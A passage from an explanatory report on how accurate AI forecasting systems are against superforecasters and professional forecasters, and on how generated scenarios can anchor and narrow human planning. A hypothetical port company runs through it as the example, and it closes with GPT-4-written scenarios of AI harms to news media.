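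A test with few questions can miss a real difference between two forecasters, so a high p-value doesn't prove that they are equally good. The institute acknowledged that the margins of error were wide and said the results fitted parity better than a lead for AI. It announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December.

### Objections to the comparison

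The most prominent critic, Good Judgment, sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Its *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the parity report, objects that AI systems keep improving while the human benchmark dates from a single exercise in 2024. The superforecasters in that exercise also worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. They normally discuss questions in teams, which earlier experiments found to be more accurate than individuals.

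This is a good reason to think that people can do better than their ForecastBench score. But the comparison also favours people in one respect. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the comparison sets one model against the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. Some leading AI entries now combine several forecasts too, so this advantage has probably shrunk.

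Good Judgment also objects that dataset questions suit models, which can look up long data series and work out how often something has happened before. The institute agrees, so it attaches more importance to market questions. But some market questions also have answers in a database, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. There is no such data series for a port company's questions about one customer's intentions.

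The third objection is that models may copy market prices. On market questions, participants see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and they can use it as a probability. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Cassi openly used prices. Bastani and colleagues report that its early 2026 system compared each forecast with the market and let a model revise the forecast if the two disagreed significantly, which improved the score by nearly 0.01.

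Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what pure copying would earn. ForecastBench now converts Brier scores into an index on which always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. These were the market scores in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Anyone who submitted the price shown | 70.9 |
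| The institute's own baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |

Copying market prices therefore can't fully explain Cassi's score. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% was "about right". But of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest, though the superforecasters' score is based on only 57 market questions.

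The last row matters most to the port company, because no market trades on whether its largest customer will leave. Without a market price, the baseline models did little better than someone who answered 50% every time. They also had no access to news, so a current system that searches the web should do better, though we can't tell from this comparison by how much.

### Professionals against bots

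Metaculus runs a contest that avoids many of these problems. Ten professional forecasters and a large number of AI systems, called bots, answer the same new questions in the same season. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals have three days for each question and can discuss it and see each other's forecasts. Bots can't see those forecasts, although a bot that searches the web might find market prices for similar questions.

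Metaculus then compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. If an event happens, the bots' score is

$$100\times\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}$$

A negative score means that the professionals were more accurate. The average scores per question have been:

| Contest | Bots' score | Clear win for the professionals? |
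|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If an event happens after the professionals gave it an 80% chance, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 65%, and a score of −0.26 means that they gave it 79.8%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports the summer result. The professionals' lead has a p-value of 0.935, so it is not evidence of a real difference. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large leads in earlier contests to support its position, but the two 2026 contests do not provide that support.

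The professionals still did better as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. But in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who had doubted a year earlier that models could compete, now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, which builds forecasting systems. He notes that bots held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus tournament that August.

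On questions of this kind, the best AI systems are roughly as accurate as the best people, but the average system is less accurate. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, equivalent to giving about 71% where the professionals gave 80%. In the spring, the best of 65 bots that Metaculus ran with one simple prompt came 18th out of 173. A planner who casually asks a general assistant for a probability may not get the accuracy of a specialised system, which can make dozens of searches and model calls for one forecast.

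### Questions that somebody else wrote

In both ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests, forecasters answer questions that someone else has already written and judged worth asking. A typical spring question, with a set date and a definite answer, asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but most of its questions with known answers are short-term.

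A scenario exercise has to find the questions before anyone can forecast the answers. In the earlier example, none of the model's 20 scenarios had the port's largest customer building its own terminal, and even a perfect forecaster couldn't have warned the company about that future until somebody asked about it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that no benchmark tests the skill of finding questions. In Good Judgment's own trials, models wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or had ambiguous conditions for deciding the answer. The paper gives no numbers, and the models of that time are no longer the strongest, but benchmarks still don't test this skill.

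There is very little against which to check a model's probabilities for distant futures. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two AI systems for the probability that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could be wrong in the same way. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that the errors of people and models tend to be correlated. Telling a model to concentrate on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. A model that agrees with the strategy director's estimate therefore gives her less confirmation than an independent expert would.

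### Growth that stops

Many scenarios depend on whether a trend will continue. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a case in which more capable models made worse long-range forecasts. They gave models the first 12 weeks of case counts from US measles seasons between 1928 and 1962, without labels, and asked for a range of possible values in later weeks. The more capable models were more accurate two weeks ahead (a rank correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy) but less accurate twenty weeks ahead (−0.41).

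The stronger models extrapolated the accelerating rise in cases, but epidemics peak and decline. The extrapolation greatly raised the top of their range, the value they gave cases only a 10% chance of exceeding. More capable models were also less accurate on COVID-19 cases, US house prices before the crash and hyperinflation. They were more accurate on artificial series that grew by a constant amount before a crash, so the problem comes from accelerating growth that later stops or reverses.

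Yes-or-no questions can hide this failure. Suppose two models both give a 90% chance that the port will handle more than a million containers in 2035. The first puts the top of its range at two million and the second at twenty million. If the port handles 1.2 million, both have a Brier score of 0.01, but a company that built for the second model's upper range would have wasted a fortune. Merrill and colleagues therefore used a measure that adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold:

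$$\text{CRPS}=\int \bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge x]\bigr)^2\,dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be at most $z$, $x$ is the actual value, and $\mathbf{1}[z\ge x]$ is 1 when $z \ge x$ and 0 otherwise. A far-fetched upper range raises the score at every threshold $z$ between $x$ and the top of that range.

A planner would normally tell the model what the numbers represent. Doing so reversed the effect for COVID-19 and weakened it for house prices and measles, but made no difference for hyperinflation. Given figures from Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 said that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but it still followed the trend, and its middle forecast was about seven million times too high. Models were compared only with one another, so people might extrapolate just as badly. To correct for this problem, planners can ask the model separately what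 could end the growth, then ask for a range that includes that possibility.

### If the port builds the terminal

Planners also need conditional forecasts, such as how likely the largest customer is to leave if the port builds a second terminal. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026) that they had tested conditional questions about a year earlier, and that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The staff expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test, but in November 2026 they still thought that models were behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

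Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what a decision would cause. The company will probably build a second terminal only if trade is booming, and booming trade also helps it keep customers. In scenarios with a second terminal, customers may therefore be more likely to stay, even if the terminal has no effect on them. To measure the effects of decisions directly, the institute's researchers are using a strategy game that they can replay with a single change.

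*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) applied the same idea to business. It used a simulator built from a real bank's call records to create contact centres for 14 fictional banks. Ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, forecast the effects of changes such as cutting staff or adding an AI voice agent. The simulator then replayed the same calls with and without each change.

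On average, every model predicted the direction of every effect correctly, including some that weren't obvious. Coaching, for example, made more callers hang up, because it took staff off the phones. But every model overstated the size of three effects:

| Change | Models' average forecasts | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI help for staff shortens each call | 9.0–12.6 seconds | 8.6 seconds |
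| Offering to call people back shortens the wait | 1.1–5.4 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| An AI voice agent leads to more repeat calls | 0.46–0.58 percentage points | 0.10 points |

The last forecast was about five times too high. One possible cause is that the models had access to sellers' exaggerated claims about these products. Siddiqui and Perera haven't tested this explanation, and it fits the third row poorly, since more repeat calls are a drawback of the product. The "true" effects of AI tools are also partly the researchers' assumptions, because the call records come from 1999, long before such tools existed. Still, models made a similar error in the household study described earlier, where they exaggerated how much people would spend after a rise in income.

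The study compared models with a search program and with a forecast of no effect, but not with human managers, who can also misjudge the size of an effect. For example, in July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that a voice bot would replace 45 jobs. The staff union reported rising call volumes, and the bank reversed the decision a month later.

The models also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Their ranges should have contained the simulated effect 80% of the time. The leading forecasters' ranges did so 80% to 100% of the time, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash the figure was often only 11% to 50%. For a port scenario, it is reasonable to start from the direction of the effect the model predicts and look for a measured case before relying on its size.

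### Probabilities that contradict one another

The director can find some errors before the outcomes are known. If a model gives a 10% chance that the shipping route closes and a 15% chance that the route closes and trade falls, at least one estimate is wrong, because adding detail to a scenario can't make it more probable.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models for such contradictions using share prices. One model gave a 40% chance of a small fall, 38.33% of a small rise and 81.67% of one or the other. The first two add up to 78.33%, so someone betting at these odds could make a profit whatever happened. They measured contradiction by the largest guaranteed profit, which varied about a hundredfold between models, although the models' Brier scores were all close to 0.2.

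Contradictions increased when questions linked two companies or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make them ten times as large. A scenario likewise combines several drivers and surrounds them with narrative. It is therefore safer to ask for probabilities of short, dated statements than of finished stories. It is also safer to ask about each outcome and its opposite in separate conversations. If the scenarios don't overlap, their probabilities plus that of "none of these" should add up to 100%.

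Passing such checks doesn't make a forecast right, since a model's probabilities can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. Failing them is more informative. *Latent Coherence* (2026) found that a model's answer was more likely to be wrong when its probabilities for an item repeatedly contradicted one another. A persuasive explanation is a weaker signal, because fluent reasoning can accompany badly judged probabilities, as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns.

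### Why accurate probabilities don't secure a wide set

Suppose the port company has perfect probabilities for four futures that don't overlap. Its accountants estimate, in millions of dollars, what each would cost if the company kept to its present plan. Multiplying each future's probability by its cost gives the expected loss from that future.

| Future | Probability | Cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
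| Trade grows more slowly than planned | 60% | 5 | 3.0 |
| A rival port cuts its prices | 18% | 5 | 0.9 |
| Tariffs rise | 12% | 10 | 1.2 |
| A war closes the shipping route | 10% | 100 | 10.0 |

If the company has room for three scenarios and keeps the most likely ones, it drops the war. Those three cover 90% of the probability but only about a third of the expected loss. Better forecasts wouldn't fix this, because the probabilities are already perfect. The company's mistake is choosing scenarios by probability, since the most likely futures aren't necessarily the ones that most need a plan.

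The Brier score gives a forecaster little reason to be careful about the war. If an event's real chance is $q$ and a forecaster always says $p$, the average score is

$$q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The first part is unavoidable. If the forecaster says 1% when the real chance is 10%, the second part adds 0.09², or 0.0081. That is less than half the gap between models and superforecasters in early 2026, yet the error would cut the expected loss from the war from 10 to 1 and move the war from first place to third. A system could therefore do well on a benchmark and still understate the probability of the rare futures that matter most.

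The director doesn't need a precise probability. The war has the largest expected loss as long as its chance is above 3%, so the ranking is the same whether a model's estimate is 6% or 14%. The cost estimate needs as much attention. If the estimate of 100 were exaggerated fivefold, as in the voice-agent forecasts, the real cost would be 20, the war's expected loss would be 2, and slow growth would rank first. The port's engineers and accountants can check the cost estimate now, unlike the probability of the war, which nobody can check yet.

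## Showing generated scenarios to human planners

The port's strategy director now has a wide set of scenarios, with a rough probability and cost for each. She could send them to ten colleagues before a meeting and invite edits. Her colleagues might correct some dates and tone down a few claims, but still end the meeting with the scenarios the model wrote.

The likely reason is anchoring, the influence of a first number, idea or story on later judgement. People who are shown a number start from it and often don't move far enough away. A finished scenario also changes the task from asking what could happen to the port to asking what is wrong with the draft, which planners can answer without ever thinking of another future. A fluent draft makes this worse because it looks complete. In the Time Machine workshops, groups often wanted to stay with the first scenario they received.

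Planners editing a generated scenario may also correct a wrong tonnage but miss a wrong assumption about trade. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), people solved mathematics problems alongside two simulated students. Alice understood the concepts but made arithmetic errors, while Charlie calculated accurately but misunderstood the concepts. People rated Alice more harshly on nearly every quality, possibly because arithmetic errors are easier to spot than conceptual ones.

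People also anchor on their own first ideas, but colleagues who write alone each start from different ones. If they all read the same draft first, they start from the same ideas. A draft can therefore improve each person's thinking and still narrow the range of ideas the group discusses.

The evidence below comes from related tasks, some much closer to planning than others. None of these experiments gave planners a set of generated scenarios and then counted how many futures they considered.

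### Judging startups and improving a product

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* reports an experiment with 348 people who had held jobs with responsibility for business strategy. They watched pitch videos for two startups, listed the pros and cons of each, and chose the one they expected to do better. The startup selling a water-filter bottle had succeeded, and the one selling a charging device had failed. Some participants had a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and some had only three minutes per startup.

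The researchers sorted the pros and cons into ten categories, such as costs and market size, and counted how many categories each person covered across the two startups.

| Condition | Categories covered | Chose the successful startup |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot, unlimited time | 4.10 | 62% |
| Chatbot, unlimited time | 9.42 | 66% |
| No chatbot, three minutes | 3.23 | 54% |
| Chatbot, three minutes | 4.15 | 65% |

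The chatbot made the lists broader, especially when people had time to use it. But the experiment's design partly explains this result, because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to organise its pros and cons by the same criteria they used for scoring.

They also found that chatbot users' lists were further from the average list, and interpreted this as less consensus. That doesn't show that the users disagreed with one another, because long lists tend to be further from the average than short ones. Two people who copied the same long list would both count as unusual.

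Broader lists did not lead to significantly better choices. Across both time conditions, 65% of chatbot users chose the successful startup, compared with 58% of the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 points worse to 18 points better, so the chatbot may have helped. Everyone judged the same two startups, and the result could have been different with another pair.

However, chatbot users felt more overloaded and felt less ownership of their lists. Under the time limit, they recalled an average of 1.44 of their own points, compared with 1.99 for people without the chatbot. The group with both a chatbot and a time limit felt the most time pressure, so a long set of generated scenarios may be least useful to colleagues who receive it just before a meeting.

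The experiment by Cristofaro and colleagues, in which moderate use of AI worked best, included an exercise closer to scenario writing. The 252 professionals had 90 minutes to propose extensions of a new vacuum cleaner. Three of the four groups first imagined the company's next ten years. Of these three, one worked without AI, one exchanged 5 to 15 messages with ChatGPT, and one exchanged at least 16. Three experts scored each proposal from 3 to 9 for business potential, distinctiveness and feasibility.

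The group that skipped the exercise in thinking about the future averaged 5.10, and the group that did it without AI averaged 6.25. Moderate use of ChatGPT raised the average to 7.20, but heavy use lowered it to 5.35, almost eliminating the benefit of the exercise. In the heavy-use condition, 44% of responses described feeling overwhelmed. Without AI, 40% described getting stuck on initial ideas, which supports the point that people also anchor on their own thoughts.

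The boundary of 15 messages shouldn't become a rule. The researchers chose it based on a pilot with 18 people. The main experiment took place in September 2023, and a current model can produce a long report from one message, so the number of messages is a poor measure of how much material someone has to absorb. The heavy users also had to reach a quota, which may have wasted some of their time. The experts scored the quality of the proposals, so the results don't show whether ChatGPT led different people to the same ideas.

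### Taking advice on a number

The pull of a number is easier to measure. If someone makes a first estimate, sees advice and then gives a final estimate, the weight of the advice is

$$w=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it. Suppose a manager at the port thinks the main shipping route has a 20% chance of closing, then sees a model's estimate of 60%. With a weight of 0.55, the manager's final estimate will be 42%.

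In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) estimated such weights in an online game. Over 32 rounds, 69 people acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. The researchers wrote all the advice beforehand and labelled it as coming from a city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

Participants gave an estimated weight of 0.65 to the city's AI and 0.55 to both the personal AI and the human expert. The margins of error overlap widely, and a different averaging method gave the human expert slightly more weight than either AI. The results therefore show no clear sign that people follow a number more closely because it comes from AI. When participants saw both AI recommendations, they gave 0.37 of the weight to the city's AI, 0.28 to the personal AI and 0.35 to their own first forecast.

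Average forecast errors fell by 34% to 41% in the three parts of the game after people received the advice. Some of this improvement might have happened anyway, since no comparison group reconsidered its forecasts without advice. The improvement also depended on the advice the researchers had chosen, so it shows that people can benefit from decent advice without showing that AI provides it.

In some rounds, participants had to type a code before they could see the personal assistant's forecast. They got the forecast in 51% of rounds with a four-character code, but in only 20% with a ten-character code and the shortest time limit. The tasks changed along with the codes, so the codes may not explain the whole drop. Still, a small obstacle may be enough to keep people from seeing a model's estimate before they write down their own.

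Liu and Sinchaisri also tried to cancel the assistant's errors with errors in the opposite direction. If the right answer was 500 and the assistant had said 560, the city's system would say 440. The average final error was 24.9 with this correction and 30.3 without it, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 15.4 points better to 4.5 points worse. The method also requires knowing the right answer, so a consultant who exaggerated a scenario to offset what the client's chatbot would probably say would be guessing.

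### Executives, ChatGPT and Nvidia's share price

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes a 2025 experiment that compared AI advice with a conversation among colleagues. More than 300 managers and executives saw a chart of Nvidia's share price and forecast what it would be a month later. Some then consulted ChatGPT on their own, while others talked in small groups without it, and everyone revised their forecast.

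The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while the people who had talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their first ones, while the peer groups' revised forecasts proved more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

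The accuracy result depends on one share price in one month. If Nvidia's shares had risen sharply, the same optimism would have looked like good judgement. The change in the forecasts is more informative. It is consistent with *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025), which found that language models extrapolate share-price trends too far and give ranges that are too narrow. In a scenario meeting, a model's growth forecast could make everyone more optimistic in the same way.

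The experiment can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of working alone, because nobody consulted ChatGPT and then talked to colleagues. The version of ChatGPT used also had no live market data. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), however, cites an earlier study in which language-model assistants improved people's forecasts. The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best people on short-term questions, so the larger risk on those questions may be giving their advice too little weight. That record gives planners much less reason to trust them on a port's prospects in 2040.

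### When people think AI has predicted their choice

A prediction may influence people who never see it. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this on 1,305 people, mostly with a version of Newcomb's paradox. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted both. The contents were fixed before the participant chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

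In the first study, 41% of people gave up the certain dollar when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, 42% to 45% did so with the AI and 15% with a random process. No real prediction took place in either study. In a later five-round study, the AI always predicted that people in one group would take both boxes, so Box B was empty every time. They saw the prediction and the outcome after each round, but 31% took only Box B in the last round.

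Some philosophers defend taking one box because the choice is evidence of the prediction, so people who take one box should expect to find it full. By that reasoning, one box is the better choice only if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. But participants put the AI's accuracy at only about 62% on average, which makes one box worth $1.86 (0.62 × 3) and both worth $2.14 (1 + 0.38 × 3). Those who took one box also didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than did those who took both.

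Human experts' predictions also had this effect, and it was somewhat larger than with AI predictions. In stories about situations such as a job interview, 37% of choices followed the one-box pattern when a human expert had made the prediction, compared with 27% when an AI had and 11% when nobody had.

These experiments did not test scenario planning. Participants chose between two options, and nobody counted the futures they considered, so the paper's title overstates its results. The closest parallel in planning is a scenario that describes what the organisation itself will do. If a generated scenario describes the port's board delaying the terminal until 2032, the board may start to treat the delay as settled. Writers can avoid this by describing what happens around the port and leaving the board's decisions open.

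### Stories that make one future feel close

People often neglect risks they have never experienced, and vivid writing can help. *The As-If Machine* reports two experiments in which people spent six or seven minutes writing a story about their own lives. A language model used personal details to write the opening and then suggested short continuations. In one experiment (1,007 people), the story involved a 14-month wait to see a specialist, caused by cuts in funding for medical training. In the other (894 people), it involved an attack on satellites that disrupted the participant's day.

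One comparison group read a story by an expert, and another used the same writing system for an unrelated fantasy, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how many standard deviations higher the personalised stories scored (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary).

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Risk feels closer, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
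| Risk feels closer, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| More support for policy, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| More support for policy, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.38 places the average participant above about 65% of the comparison group. The risks felt closer to participants in both studies, but policy views changed much more on satellites than on science funding. The researchers suggest that people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years.

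Some participants realised from the stories how much of an ordinary evening depends on satellites, including card payments. A port's managers might learn something similar from a story about one working day after the main shipping route has closed.

The same technique can exaggerate a future, because a story can make an event feel closer without making it more likely. Neither study measured whether participants' concern matched the size of the risk. In the satellite study, 29 of 78 substantive complaints were that the story was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Such complaints were more common there than in the science study, yet participants' views moved further, so readers' doubts may not protect them much. Some people also became absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy behind it.

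The studies measured reactions immediately and covered only bad futures. The expert's story about science funding also described a girl's recovery from cancer, so the stories compared differed in more than personalisation. Even so, a planner has reason to give every scenario in a set the same length and amount of personal detail. If only the war scenario has a frightened harbour master, the group may spend too much on preparing for war.

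### How each person can gain while the group loses

Suppose five planners work alone and each thinks of three futures, with no overlap, so the group has 15. If each planner instead takes the same five futures from a model and adds one of their own, everyone has six futures, twice as many as before. But the group has only ten, because five of each planner's six are shared.

The loss comes from the ten human ideas that nobody wrote down. If the planners had listed their own three futures before adding the model's five, each would have had eight and the group would have had 20. So the order of work could matter more than whether people use a model.

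In 2024, Doshi and Hauser reported an experiment in which writers given ideas by a language model wrote more creative stories, but the stories were more alike. In a brainstorming experiment by Anderson and colleagues from the same year, ChatGPT users each had more ideas, but the ideas were more similar across the group. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, attribute the similarity among the brainstormed ideas to ChatGPT suggesting similar ideas to different people.

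The most useful follow-up compares introducing AI at two different points in the work. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors and explain them. One group worked without AI, a second received AI suggestions for both the metaphors and the explanations, and a third thought of the metaphors themselves and had AI help only with the explanations. The table shows the average similarity of the metaphors to the centre of their group, so a higher number means less variety.

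| Condition | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| People choose the metaphor, AI helps explain it | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The metaphors became clearly more alike when the AI supplied the ideas, but their variety did not fall significantly when people chose the metaphor first. Without AI, non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than native speakers', but this difference was no longer detectable when the AI made the suggestions.

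When Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors together with their explanations, the third group's texts were also more alike than those written without AI. The AI had left the ideas varied but made the writing style more uniform. That matters less for scenarios, as long as readers don't mistake similar prose for similar futures. The result also relies on a similarity score, which is a poor guide to how many different ideas a set contains.

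Independent readers rated individual metaphors more highly when the AI had supplied the ideas. A manager who wants to impress the board therefore has a reason to start with the model, even though the company would get a wider range of ideas if everyone started without it. People may not wait to use the model on their own, so whoever runs the meeting has to decide when they use it.

Dong and Yakura also tried replacing the writers with simulated people with the same ages, education and first languages. The best model produced about 75% as much variety as the people who worked without AI. Higher temperatures increased variety up to a point, but the one setting that went further made about one word in seven gibberish.

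In the writing experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people wrote essays alone, with one general assistant, or with two assistants that had different roles. Both kinds of assistance improved the essays, but ideas varied more between writers who used two assistants than between those who used one. The two assistants also ran on different models, so the greater variety may have come from the models, the roles or both.

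Inoshita and colleagues had a model rewrite 1,375 student essays under three instructions. Differences in how the essays held together shrank by 70% to 78%, while the essays came to differ more in their range of perspectives. Asking for specific improvements to the argument also made the essays differ more in depth of argument, but a vaguer request did not. The students took no part in the rewriting, so the study did not test anchoring. But the results suggest that planners who want a model to polish their scenarios should specify what it may change.

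### When many organisations use similar models

The same arithmetic applies to a whole industry. Suppose ten port companies plan separately, and each has a 30% chance of overlooking a particular future. On average, three will overlook it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten overlook it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten instead adopt the output of one model with the same 30% chance of overlooking it, the average is still three, but the chance that all ten overlook it is 30%.

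A shared gap can do more harm than ten separate ones. Ships can go elsewhere if one port is unprepared for a closed shipping route, but if every port is unprepared, the ports will all need the same rail wagons and storage space in the same week. Customers and insurers also can't find the gap by comparing the ports' plans.

Using different models offers some protection. If five companies used one model and five used another, and the models' gaps were independent, the chance of an omission shared by all ten would fall from 30% to 9% (0.3²). Real models are less independent. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that better prompts can make individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different providers' models still tend to converge.

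Different models don't make identical errors, though. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, three different models became more accurate after reviewing one another's forecasts, while identical copies of one model did not improve. A second model may therefore detect something the first missed, which another copy of the first is less likely to do.

The case of ten companies copying one model is an extreme illustration. Each company would give the model different facts and edit the results, and its staff would bring their own knowledge. People in the same industry also read the same reports and hire the same consultants, so their mistakes were never fully independent. None of these studies compared the plans of organisations that use the same model with those of organisations that don't, and the size of the effect is unknown.

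### Who should go first

Researchers have tested some orders of human and model work, but on tasks much simpler than scenario planning.

| Order of work | Closest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model suggests ideas, then people write | Metaphors | Ideas are more alike than without AI |
| People choose the idea, then the model helps with wording | Metaphors | Ideas stay about as varied, but full texts become more alike |
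| People list ideas, then the model adds more | Two earlier studies cited by Dong and Yakura | More original ideas survive than when the model starts |
| People write, then the model only criticises | Mathematics tutoring | People do better on a later test, but nobody measured variety |

The evidence for the last row is the weakest. In the mathematics experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people answered a problem, and a simulated tutor then gave hints instead of the solution. On a later test without help, they answered 59% of questions correctly, compared with 42% for people who had received no feedback. Some of that gain may come from spending longer on the problems. A scenario has no correct answer to hint at, and a model that readily accepts people's premises may not challenge the assumptions they share. Having a model criticize scenarios after people have written them is still sensible,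 because the criticism can't replace ideas that are already on paper.

Writing first has a drawback too, since people can get stuck on their initial ideas, as the professionals did. It is therefore probably best for people to write their own futures first and see the model's soon afterwards. At the port, each manager would spend twenty minutes alone listing possible futures, in whichever language comes most easily. The director would combine the lists and add the model's futures, without labelling them, before opening the discussion. For probabilities, everyone would write down an estimate before seeing the model's.

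The director can also test the order herself. She could give half the group the model's scenarios at the start and have the other half write first, then count the futures in each half's list that the model had not suggested. With five people in each half, one meeting would prove little. If she repeated the comparison at several meetings and assigned people at random each time, she would have direct evidence on scenario planning, which none of these experiments provides. She could combine the two lists after each meeting so that the port wouldn't lose any ideas.

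## Using generated scenarios for AI policy and crisis planning

The port company is invented, but a published study followed many of the same steps. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 write scenarios in which AI harms the news media and their audience. The model then rewrote each scenario as if a new law were in force, and members of the public rated both versions. A 2026 follow-up study used a few of the same scenarios to search about two billion combinations of policies.

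### The harms GPT-4 left out

The researchers started from a list of 50 harms in ten themes, such as labour, security and well-being. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) had compiled it for *Anticipating Impacts* from 119 short scenarios written by news consumers, content creators and technology developers living in the EU. To exclude text written by chatbots, the three researchers blocked pasting on the survey page and discarded 17 scenarios that showed at least two warning signs, such as a very short writing time.

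Barnett and colleagues first gave GPT-4 only the name of each theme, without the list of harms, and asked for ten scenarios per theme. The scenarios covered every listed harm for only one theme, trustworthiness. Of the four harms listed under well-being, mental harm appeared in nine of the ten scenarios, addiction and damaged reputations in two each, and physical harm in none.

Ten scenarios are too few to show that a model never writes about a topic. If physical harm normally appeared in a quarter of GPT-4's well-being scenarios, a batch of ten would include none about one time in 18 (0.75¹⁰). The stronger evidence is that when the researchers asked for physical harm by name, GPT-4 wrote about anxiety and paranoia instead.

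Barnett and colleagues then asked GPT-4 for three scenarios about each of the 50 harms, naming the harm in each prompt. Two of them checked whether the scenarios showed the right harm, and only 39 harms passed. GPT-4 couldn't produce usable scenarios about discrimination, possibly because its safety training steered it away from the subject. When asked about abstract harms, such as a lack of accountability, it typically wrote about misinformation or errors instead. Every scenario about social cohesion involved polarisation, whatever the prompt had asked for.

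The list therefore helped a great deal, but someone still had to read the results, because a planner who assumed that 50 requests had produced 50 different harms would have been wrong about 11 of them. Current models follow instructions much better than GPT-4 did in early 2024, so they would probably fail less often when asked for a harm by name.

The comparison also favours people, because the list contains only harms that people had thought of. GPT-4 would have received no credit for describing a harm that none of the 119 writers mentioned. Physical harm may be rare in human scenarios too. Kieslich and colleagues record that both news consumers and technology developers mentioned it, which could mean as few as two people. A large group of writers has an advantage because one person's unusual idea is enough to put a harm on the list.

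### What the ratings measure

The study used Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires companies to be open about certain uses of AI. GPT-4 received the exact text and rewrote each scenario to take account of it. The researchers then recruited 234 people in the United States. About six people read each pair, half of them starting with the rewritten version, and rated both scenarios on scales from 1 to 5.

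| What people rated | Original scenario | Average change under the law |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3.66 | −0.38 |
| Number of people affected | 3.79 | −0.23 |
| How specific the risk is to vulnerable people | 3.06 | −0.13 |
| Plausibility | 3.94 | −0.03 |

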